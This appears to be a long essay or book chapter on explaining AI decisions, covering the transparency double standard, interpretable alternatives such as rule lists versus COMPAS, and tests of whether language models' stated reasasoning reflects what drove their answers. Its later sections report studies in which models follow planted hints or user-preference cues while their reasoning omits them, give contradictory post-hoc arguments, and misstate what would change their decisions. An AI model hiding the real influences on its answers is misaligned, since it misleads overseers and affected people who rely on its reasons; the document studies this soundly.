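Nobody asks a judge for a causal account of what happened in her brain. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and three colleagues, argues that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard by comparison. It criticizes a 2018 report in which a UK House of Lords committee opposed using any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and his colleagues reply that people can't fully explain their decisions either. People often give false reasons without knowing it. Judges have wide discretion, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

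People explain their decisions to one another in terms of beliefs and aims. If Mary stays in on a Saturday night, it's enough to know that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance, and Zerilli and colleagues think machines should offer something similar. For example, a car insurer's system could list how strongly a driver's age, experience and night driving counted for or against him, or tell him that he would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of his driving had been at night. They support a right to an explanation, but think the strictness of the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. They would accept a stricter standard for machines if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

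Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces that argument to two premises: that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if they are, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise, which does look weak. If neither a judge nor a machine can tell a prisoner the real reason for his sentence, he has grounds to complain about both.

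The claim that people are just as opaque is also shaky, because participants in Morris and colleagues' studies were good at reporting what had mattered to them in choosing a home. Still, Zerilli and colleagues are probably right about why people ask more of machines. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, summarises research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people wrongly believe they understand how others decide. But that could be a reason to ask more of judges and doctors rather than less of machines.

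Zerilli and colleagues also don't separate clearly enough how technical an explanation is from whether it is true. The insurer's list uses everyday words, but it is still a claim about causes. If the price depended mainly on monthly mileage and hardly on age, the list is wrong, however easy it is to read. An explanation that gives ordinary reasons therefore needs testing as much as a technical one.

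Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a stricter standard for algorithms in some cases. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. The aircraft's automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. An engineer needs to know that the design let one faulty sensor cause a disaster. It is no use telling them only that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people are more responsible for what an algorithm does because they can inspect and change it more easily than a brain.

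Günther and Kasirzadeh also discuss systems whose internal workings don't match any human concept. An image classifier might rely on a complicated formula that combines the colours of separate pixels. Learning that it would have reported a dog if one pixel had been blue wouldn't give anyone a reason in the ordinary sense, or help them predict its answer for the next picture. They conclude that explanations of such systems have to refer to the design.

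The crash shows that somebody must be able to get a causal account, but not that everyone affected should receive one. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that letting people scrutinize a system's inner workings is not the best way to secure fairness, trust or the chance to contest a decision. The argument about pixels is less convincing for language models, because researchers can now name some of the features inside them, such as the one for a number ending in 9. A loan applicant would learn very little about why a network refused her from a description of its design.

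### Reasons as commitments

Peters (2022) answers Zerilli and colleagues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* by looking at what people do after they give a reason. If a recruiter says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience and then hires someone equally inexperienced, her colleagues will probably criticise her, so she has a motive to make experience count from then on. Even if her reason was false when she gave it, it becomes a better guide to her later decisions. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping.

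Some follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments support this. People who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to pick it when they saw the same pair again. Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate policy statements, then led some to believe they had endorsed the opposite view. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for that view. Their opinions shifted toward it, and the shift was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

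Peters considers AI systems in which one program makes a decision and another explains it. For example, the first program might predict reoffending from ethnicity while the second cites age. The explaining program has no influence on the predictions, so its explanation stays wrong until a programmer corrects it. Peters warns that even ordinary-sounding explanations of this kind can mislead people, because they are used to hearing reasons from someone who will try to act in line with them.

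Peters's evidence that people stick to their reasons is weaker than he suggests. He points out that people seldom accuse one another of inconsistency. But noticing an inconsistency usually requires comparing many decisions, and a refused loan applicant sees only the one about her. The estate agents in Tucson could have cited the features of a house for years without anyone noticing how much the asking price influenced them. Peters also acknowledges that he knows of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

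In a language model, unlike the systems that Peters discussed, the same network produces both the decision and the explanation. Once a model has written that it refused an applicant because of her low income, that sentence can affect later decisions in the same conversation. Writing it doesn't change the model's weights, so it has no effect on an applicant considered in a new conversation unless the surrounding software saves the reason and supplies it again.

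A model's statements about itself could still be useful if they predicted its behaviour for some other reason. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested this by asking models how often they behaved in certain ways and comparing their answers with what they did. The researchers asked the same questions about capable AI assistants in general. Models answered modestly more accurately when given more information, but not when asked about themselves rather than about assistants in general. The researchers conclude that models have a theory of how AI behaves, not a model of themselves. So these models failed a version of the test that Nisbett and Wilson set for people, which the people choosing homes had passed.

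Other research is more mixed. *Strangers to Themselves* cites several studies that found persistent gaps between what models say and what they do, and several others that found stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models almost always rate themselves as knowledgeable but routinely state falsehoods with confidence. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) points to similar mismatches on questionnaires about traits such as honesty, and proposes training models so that their self-descriptions match their behaviour.

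There is also some evidence that choices can shape reasons, whereas Peters's argument needs reasons to shape later choices. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models trained to predict the choices of someone with symptoms such as paranoia. The models then produced matching interpretations of events, for example that other people were ignoring them, although they hadn't been trained on feelings or inner monologue.

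So Peters's objection still applies to language models, at least from one conversation to the next. But an organisation can supply the missing commitment itself. If a bank tells applicants that income and debt decide the outcome, it can write that rule into the model's instructions and check later decisions against it.

### When a good record is enough, and when to refuse an opaque model

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, proven accuracy often matters more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible but false theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would keep cancer from coming back, until trials showed that the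 theory was false. Many people also expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer and died at higher rates than those who didn't take them, and the researchers stopped the trial early. London argues that patients may die if doctors reject the most accurate system because nobody can explain it.

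Even when a system scores well, London would restrict it to the task researchers have tested it on, compare it with existing care in trials that measure effects on patients, and keep checking it once hospitals are using it.

In a well-known case, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting pneumonia deaths gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. The researchers chose a less accurate model in which they could see and adjust the weight given to asthma. London argues that the network was right about who was likely to die under standard care, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who most needs intensive care, which is a different question.

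He is right, but somebody has to notice the difference first. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the extra care too. Someone reading a simple model could see straight away that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and ask why.

Rudin would rather not use an opaque model for such decisions if there is a good alternative. She is especially critical of using another program to explain the opaque one. If its explanations matched the original model perfectly, there would be no need for the original. If a tenth of them are wrong, nobody knows which ones. She recommends interpretable models, which are simple or structured enough for people to see how they reach their results.

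Many people assume that such models must be less accurate. Rudin's main counterexample is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its owner keeps the formula secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three short rules had similar error rates:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
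- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

A defendant can check these rules against his own record, and can object that it's unfair to count his age or sex against him. A judge can see that they leave out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this. The length of the COMPAS form also makes mistakes more likely. If staff have a 1% chance of getting each of 130 entries wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error.

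Rudin explains the success of simple models by arguing that a limited set of data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. She suggests a rule that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs as well. A weaker version would make organisations that introduce opaque models report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

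Her case is strongest for information that fits in a table with meaningful columns, such as age or debt. Three short rules aren't enough to interpret a doctor's letter. But a bank could use a language model to extract the figures from an application and then apply a short, published formula to them. The loan officer could check the figures against the documents, and the applicant could check the formula.

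London and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. Rudin's rule applies where an interpretable model does as well as an opaque one, and London's argument matters most where the interpretable model does worse. The harder cases are those where the opaque system is only slightly more accurate. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Philosophers at Monash University reply that a preference for accurate but opaque systems could deserve the same name, because patients may do better with a less accurate system that doctors can interpret. To find out, a hospital would have to compare how patients fare when doctors use each system, not just how accurate each system is.

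### Choosing an account

Someone who has to decide what to ask for can take these steps:

1. List the people who need an account and what each will do with it, such as repair the system, act on its advice, contest a decision or approve its use. Expect to need more than one account.
2. Find out whether an interpretable model does the job as well, by testing both on the same cases. If it does and the stakes are high, use it.
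3. If it doesn't, ask for the opaque system's record on this exact task, with people like those it will affect, compared with the current way of deciding. Without such a record, don't use the system for high-stakes decisions, however good its stated reasons sound.
4. Give the developer a causal account, and give users a justification if they have the time and knowledge to check it. If they don't, show them how reliable the system has been on similar cases.
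5. Tell the person affected what would have changed the decision, after running the system again to confirm it. Have the auditor check whether the factors behind that answer are fair ones.
6. Before giving anyone a reason, decide whether the organisation will stand by it in later cases. If so, write it down as a rule and compare later decisions with it.

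## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the answer

Researchers measured how much the asking price influenced estate agents' valuations by showing different prices to different agents, because an agent who valued the same house twice would remember the first valuation. A language model starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones unless the software supplies a record of them, so a tester can ask a question, change one detail, ask again in a new conversation, and compare both the answers and the reasons. Anyone who can send the system questions can do this. Seeing the chain of thought as well as the final answer helps, but some developers hide it.

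Researchers have mostly tested whether a model's stated reasons drove its answer by planting a hint, reversing a question, or asking the model what would change its answer and then making that change. These tests use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can show that an explanation is false but can't reveal the true one.

### Planting a hint

A hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
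2. In a new conversation, ask the same question with a hint that favours a different option, for example a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Set aside every question on which the answer did not switch to the hinted option.
4. Read the reasoning in the remaining cases and count how often it mentions the hint.

Suppose the model first answers A. After seeing the professor's opinion, it writes a page of chemical reasoning that never mentions the professor and ends with C. The opinion probably changed the answer, even though the stated reasoning omits it.

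As Richard Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, researchers at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had switched its answer, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models in training for following hints, the models followed them more often but mentioned them under 2% of the time.

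Models sometimes switch answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that models change their answers around 1% to 5% of the time because of randomness or sensitivity to wording, compared with roughly 10% to 30% when a hint is present. If a model switched by chance, the hint did not influence it, so counting its failure to mention the hint against it makes the score too low.

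Some switches to the hinted option happen by chance, and the tester can estimate how many from the switches to options that nobody hinted at. In an invented case with 200 questions and four options each, the model switches to the hinted option on 60 questions after the hint and to some other option on 20. It mentions the hint in 18 of the 60, for a raw score of 18/60 = 0.30. A model that drops its first answer has three options left, the hinted one and two others. If chance switches spread evenly among the three, the 20 switches to the two unhinted options mean about 10 per option, so about 10 of the 60 switches to the hinted option were probably chance too. That leaves about 50 switches that the hint caused, and a corrected score of 18/50 = 0.36.

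For *n* options, let *p* be the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option and *q* the share on which it switches to any unhinted one. The fraction of hinted switches that the hint really caused is then about

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

and the corrected score is the raw score divided by α, with a ceiling of 1. In the example, α = 1 − 0.10 / (2 × 0.30) ≈ 0.83, and 0.30 / 0.83 ≈ 0.36.

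This correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly across the other options, which is false if one wrong option is especially tempting. It also assumes that a model never mentions the hint when it switches by chance. The correction becomes unstable when the hint is weak. If only 12 of the 200 answers had switched to the hinted option, and 20 had still switched to other options, α would be 0.17 and the correction would multiply the raw score by six. A tester who gets an α this low needs a stronger hint.

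Open-ended questions mostly avoid the problem. In one example from *CRoS* (2026), the model must calculate the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips. The answer is 15/64, or 0.234375, but the planted hint gives 0.24609375, a figure the model is very unlikely to reach by accident.

### The same test on newer models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download), some of them from late 2025 and early 2026. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. On average, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where it had changed the answer. The lowest rate was 39.7%, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, and the highest was 89.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a poor predictor of this rate.

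Young also tested DeepSeek R1 and got 74.8%, compared with 39% in the earlier test, so the difference between 25% and 70% does not show a rise over the year. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his criterion for acknowledging a hint was broader. The choice of judge also matters a lot, so a percentage from a hint test is hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used. The 69.7% comes from having Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning. When Young instead searched for keywords and sent the unclear cases to a panel of three other models, the average rose to 82.6%, and the score of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, went from 68.3% to 98.9%.

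The percentages also leave out every case in which the hint had no effect. Excluding one kind of hint that only reordered the options, Young's experiment had 29,880 hinted runs. The answer switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of them, and in 3,115 of those the reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint. So the model followed the hint without acknowledging it in about one run in ten. An auditor who wants to know how many decisions have a hidden influence needs this figure as well as the score.

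The models' reasoning was least likely to acknowledge the hints that most resemble ordinary office life. It acknowledged the hint only 35.5% of the time when the hint was that the model itself had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, compared with 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 79.4% for an answer supposedly taken from the answer key without authorisation. A lending system is much more likely to encounter an earlier decision or a senior colleague's view than a stolen answer key.

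Using a rough keyword count, Young also found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. That may be too strong, since the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply without commentary is a reasonable response. Either way, a bank that keeps only the final answers will lose most of the mentions.

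In all these tests the hint is in the question, but in practice AI systems are often influenced by files they open. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The questions called for judgement, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a planted cue showed which side the user preferred. The researchers put the cue either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as looking up someone's email. The cue either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from raw material such as messages or browsing history.

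Gema and colleagues counted only reasoning that stated a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference. Mentioning the preference was not enough, because reasoning can note that the user is conservative and then argue the conservative side without connecting the two. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when the same words came in the user's message. They also did so less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

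Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. Instructing them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap on seven models. On Qwen 3.5, however, the gap narrowed mostly because the model disclosed less of the influence of the user's message.

Coincidence is harder to rule out in this design. Each question has two sides, and in every condition 43% to 58% of the answers matched the user's preference. Some would have matched without the cue, so there was no tailoring for the reasoning to mention. The researchers reduced this problem, but didn't eliminate it, by keeping only the cases in which the model had not committed to a side without the cue. If cues from tools simply influenced models less, coincidences would make up more of the remaining cases with tool cues and exaggerate the gap. Still, the result held for every model, and a bank whose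 system reads payslips, emails and officers' notes could usefully put its test cues in those documents.

Another approach is to check whether the stated reasoning changes when the answer does. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning a model gave when it answered the same item in opposite ways under different conditions. Pairs of reasoning that led to opposite answers were 96% as similar as pairs that led to the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning differed significantly more when its answer flipped, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear difference. Texts about the same person will share most of their words whatever they conclude, so high similarity proves little in any one case. But a reader who finds nearly the same reasoning given for "yes" and "no" should doubt that it determined the answer.

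### Reversing the question

Planted hints are artificial, and a model that doesn't mention them might still be dependable on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted hints. They asked whether X was bigger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y was bigger than X, so one correct answer had to be yes and the other no.

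When asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, reasoned that the river is in India, that the salt flat is in Argentina, and that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of those replies, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks acceptable by itself, but the two contradict each other.

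The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions about such things as the release dates of films and the locations of lakes, with ten answers to each question. Because models make ordinary mistakes, the researchers called a pair unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points. For example, it might be right nine times out of ten on one and twice out of ten on the other.
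- Across all the questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least five percentage points.
- The version it did badly on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

A model that meets all three conditions seems to favour one answer to that type of question and produce an argument for it afterwards.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
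| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% |

These rates are far lower than the failure rates in hint tests, partly because they count all pairs, not just the ones where something went wrong. The small differences at the bottom of the table probably mean little. An earlier version of the question set gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, but much of that came from ambiguous questions. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's near-perfect score with short thinking is also partly due to inconclusive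 responses. It gave at least one on 27% of the questions, compared with 6.5% when it could think for longer.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation, that changing the word order changes which facts the model recalls. The reasoning would then be faithful but start from different facts. For a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved changed facts but no change of argument, so this explanation could account for many of them. They reply that the facts were right for one version and wrong for the other, as if the model had selected them to suit its answer. But their first condition selects pairs with exactly that pattern. Stronger evidence comes from the roughly 18% of pairs in which the model kept the same facts but switched its argument, and from signs that the model's internal state partly encoded the leaning before the reasoning began.

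A bank can run the same test on its own cases. It can ask the AI whether applicant A is a safer borrower than applicant B, then whether B is safer than A. Or it can ask in one conversation whether to approve a loan and in another whether to refuse it. In each pair, the answers should be opposite, and the reasons should rest on the same facts.

A new conversation is also useful for checking a single step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had to find every whole number *n* for which an equation had solutions. It tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination" showed no solutions for *n* = 2 or higher. The final answer was right, but when the same model was shown that step in a new conversation, it called the step invalid.

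### Asking the model what would change its answer

A model's statement about what would have changed its decision is unusually easy to check, because the tester only has to make the change and run the model again.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on three simple prediction tasks. In one, the model saw a person's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol and predicted whether they had heart disease. It then had to change those details so that its prediction would flip. The researchers gave it the changed details in a new conversation, where it could not see its earlier answer. Each task used two to four facts, so they could run the model on every combination, fewer than 2,000 per task, and find the smallest change that would have flipped the prediction.

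To compare changes of different kinds, they divided each by that fact's full range and averaged the results. Suppose a task uses only age, from 20 to 80, and education. If a model changes a 30-year-old's age to 45 and leaves education the same, the average change is (15/60 + 0)/2 = 0.125. If an age of 36 would have been enough to change the answer, the smallest change was 0.05, and the model overshot by 0.075.

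When the researchers asked only for a change that would flip the prediction, the models nearly always found one, but it was usually extreme. Asked to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in 46% of cases chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such answers are correct but almost useless, just as a rejected loan applicant learns little from being told that she would have got the loan if she were a millionaire.

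When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to suggest changes that were too small. On the task of predicting income from age and education, the share of changes that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only about 15% of the answers named the true smallest change. More capable models were not clearly better. An applicant who relied on an answer that understated the change needed might spend a year meeting the stated condition and be refused again.

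Llama 3.3 70B behaved consistently on the income task but could not explain its behavior. Mayne and colleagues reworded the task 50 times to test whether the model lacked a stable rule to report. Its predictions hardly changed except near the point where they flipped, and 91.4% of the failed changes failed under every wording.

In a newer study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results. They asked ten models to judge whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. The models then had to edit the text as little as possible so that their own judgement would flip. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the edits stayed close to the original text.

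The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The newer study's ten models ranged from about one billion weights to just over 70 billion, while the smallest in the earlier study had 27 billion, so the newer study includes many small models that had a lot of room to improve. The trend also can't continue for long, because the roughly six doublings from one billion to 70 billion already add some 70 percentage points, and no success rate can pass 100%. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the text survived, which doesn't show whether a smaller edit would have worked.

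The tasks may matter even more. A model can flip a judgement about a film review by replacing "terrible" with "great", as any English reader would expect, but finding the age at which a particular model starts to predict a high income requires knowledge of that model. Nisbett and Wilson's test requires a comparison with an outsider's guesses, which Kalyvas and colleagues did not have. Larger models may just be better at identifying what makes a review positive.

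Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to name the key evidence for its judgement before editing the text. This made the edits smaller and brought them closer to the passages that human readers had marked as important. But the edits reversed the model's judgement less often, so although they looked better as explanations, they described the model less accurately.

Both studies used models that are old by late-2026 standards, so current systems may have different failure rates. The check takes little effort, and an organisation can run it on every counterfactual statement before an applicant sees it.

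### Does leaving out the hint make the reasoning false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the way researchers interpret hint tests. They argue that a chain of thought compresses a large, distributed computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. A chain of thought that omits the hint is incomplete, but what it does say may still accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

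The researchers first repeated the usual test on three small models and got the usual result, with at least 80% of the chains of thought failing. They then replaced each failed chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to it, and the chain counted as faithful. More than 20% of the failures passed this check in many of the settings, and as many as 60% did in one. In another check, which requires access to the weights, they made the model unlearn individual steps. By that measure, more than half of the failures counted as faithful for some models.

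Next they ran each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of several chains of thought would mention the hint. With the professor hint and 16 chains of thought, that chance reached nearly 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. They interpret the increase as a sign that the model had been using the hint all along and only lacked room to mention it.

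The result from 16 attempts is the weakest part of Zaman and Srivastava's case. If each attempt has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. So a model that leaves out the hint seven times in eight could produce the same result. Zaman and Srivastava point out that extra attempts hardly increased mentions of hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, which they think random mentions wouldn't explain. But random mentions would explain this if models mentioned those hints extremely rarely. Even if a model mentions the hint in at least one of 16 attempts, a doctor or loan officer reads only one explanation and may not see it.

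Their remaining experiment is more persuasive. It mixed parts of two runs to test whether the hint affects the answer directly or through the reasoning text. To measure the direct effect, they gave the model the hinted question with the reasoning it had written without the hint. To measure the effect through the text, they gave it the plain question with the reasoning it had written under the hint.

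Suppose the model initially gives the hinted option a probability of 0.10. If adding the hint to the question raises this to 0.25, the direct effect is 0.15. If swapping in the other reasoning instead raises it to 0.40, the effect through the text is 0.30. With the professor hint, the effect through the text was clearly above zero for every model and task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

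So the written argument can help determine the answer and still leave out what shaped the argument itself. An estate agent might unknowingly pick the neighbouring sales that fit the asking price and then calculate honestly from them. Her calculation would produce her valuation, and every figure in it could be correct, but it would mislead a client who wanted to know whether the asking price had influenced her.

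A cue can also make the stated reasoning matter less to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares the reasoning on 100 questions with and without a cue. Adding the cue sharply reduced the number of steps that affected the answer, even on the 37 questions where the model would have given the cued answer anyway. The number hardly changed on the five questions where the model resisted the cue, but five questions are too few to support a conclusion.

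Zaman and Srivastava's measurements also have a weakness, because they used another language model to decide whether a chain of thought mentioned the hint. That model agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but mentions were so rare that it could score well by nearly always answering no. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When they repeated two of the checks on chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words, their conclusions stayed the same.

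Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, defend the opposite-sounding position. They require four things of a faithful chain of thought:

- Its steps matter, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer.
- The answer depends on the steps, and not on something else that the steps merely dress up.
- It discloses every factor that was critical to the answer.
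- Its reasoning is sound.

A chain of thought that leaves out a decisive hint is unfaithful by the third requirement, even if the rest of it describes the computation well. Zaman and Srivastava would call it faithful but incomplete, so much of the dispute is about what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues don't require a chain of thought to report every internal computation, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Both groups recommend testing a chain of thought in several ways before relying on it.

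They do differ on how much the hint tests should worry people. Barez and colleagues give one sentence to the objection that the tests may overstate unfaithfulness. They reply that any notable degree of it remains a dangerous risk, which doesn't answer the objection. Their survey of how people use chain of thought is a better argument. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers involving chain of thought and found that 21.7% relied on the text as a real account of the model's reasoning. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did.

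For someone accountable for a decision, whether an incomplete explanation is good enough depends mostly on its purpose. It may be very helpful to a developer who wants to know which steps the model used. But if an applicant wants to know whether her postcode counted against her, an explanation that leaves out the postcode doesn't answer her question, whether it is false or only incomplete.

### What a pass and a fail each allow one to conclude

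A failed hint test shows that a factor changed the answer and the explanation left it out. After that, people should not treat the absence of a similar factor from that system's explanations as evidence that it played no part. The answer may still be right, and the reasons the model gave may still have influenced it. A failed reversal shows that at least one of two answers is wrong and that the model's stated arguments are not a rule it follows. A failed counterfactual is the most clear-cut because the model made a false prediction about its own behaviour, and an organisation should not pass that prediction on to anyone.

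A pass supports a much narrower conclusion. If a model mentions the professor every time, that is evidence that it will mention professors, but not that it will mention postcodes. Even if the model mentions the hint in all 50 cases where it switched its answer, the true rate of omission could still be as high as about 6%, by the usual 95% standard. A counterfactual that works shows that one change would have been enough to alter the answer, but not that it was the smallest or most important such change. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is often more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for certifying a correct one. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that reading chains of thought has helped reviewers find problems in some tests but led them to miss violations in another.

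Whether the answer changed at all is often the most valuable result. An auditor can run 200 loan applications twice to see how many decisions flip by chance, then change only the postcodes and run them again. If changing the postcodes flips many more decisions, the bank has a problem even if the postcode appears in the model's stated reasons every time.

Some false explanations will pass every test of this kind. Haiku adds 36 and 59 correctly in either order, and could correctly predict that changing 59 to 58 would change the answer to 94. Its claim that it carried the 1 is consistent with both results, and only examining the model's internal computation could show that the claim is false.

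## What developers can add by looking inside the model and training its self-reports

Besides asking a model questions, its developer can read or alter the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and see whether the model's reports about itself change to match. The developer can also train the model to report on itself more accurately. A bank that rents a commercial model usually can't do either, but it can ask the developer for the results, so it helps to know how much to rely on them.

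### Planting a concept

A hint test plants a cause in the text. *Concept injection*, which Lindsey used on Anthropic's Claude models in 2025, plants one in the activations instead:

1. Record the model's activations just before it responds to "Tell me about dust", and subtract the average for the same request about other words. The result is a list of numbers, called a vector, that stands for dust.
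2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. While it handles the question, add the vector to its activations at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength.
4. Ask the same question many times with nothing added, to see how often the model raises a false alarm.

Lindsey counted a response as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before using the word for that concept. The last condition matters because a model with "dust" added to its activations tends to start writing about dust, and could then work out what had happened by reading its own text.

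Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. None of the released models raised a false alarm in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Some unreleased versions, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, often raised false alarms. Models not yet trained as assistants succeeded no more often than they raised false alarms. A result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for another, even if both started from the same weights.

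To check whether an injected vector simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. The model didn't say yes any more often.

In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had changed what the model wrote even though the model denied detecting it, much as the estate agents denied the influence of the asking price. When Lindsey injected random vectors at high strength, Opus 4.1 detected something in 9 trials out of 100, but the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. So a model may correctly report that something unusual is going on but misidentify what it is. Even in the successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected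 an injection and named the right concept. Other details, such as the claim that the thought felt "overly intense", may be embellishment.

The wording of the question also made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model said yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without one, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept. Asking a model why it refused a loan is probably closer to this than to the main experiment, because the question doesn't tell the model what sort of influence to look for. A later study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tells the model that half of the trials are controls, which makes "no" as reasonable an answer as "yes".

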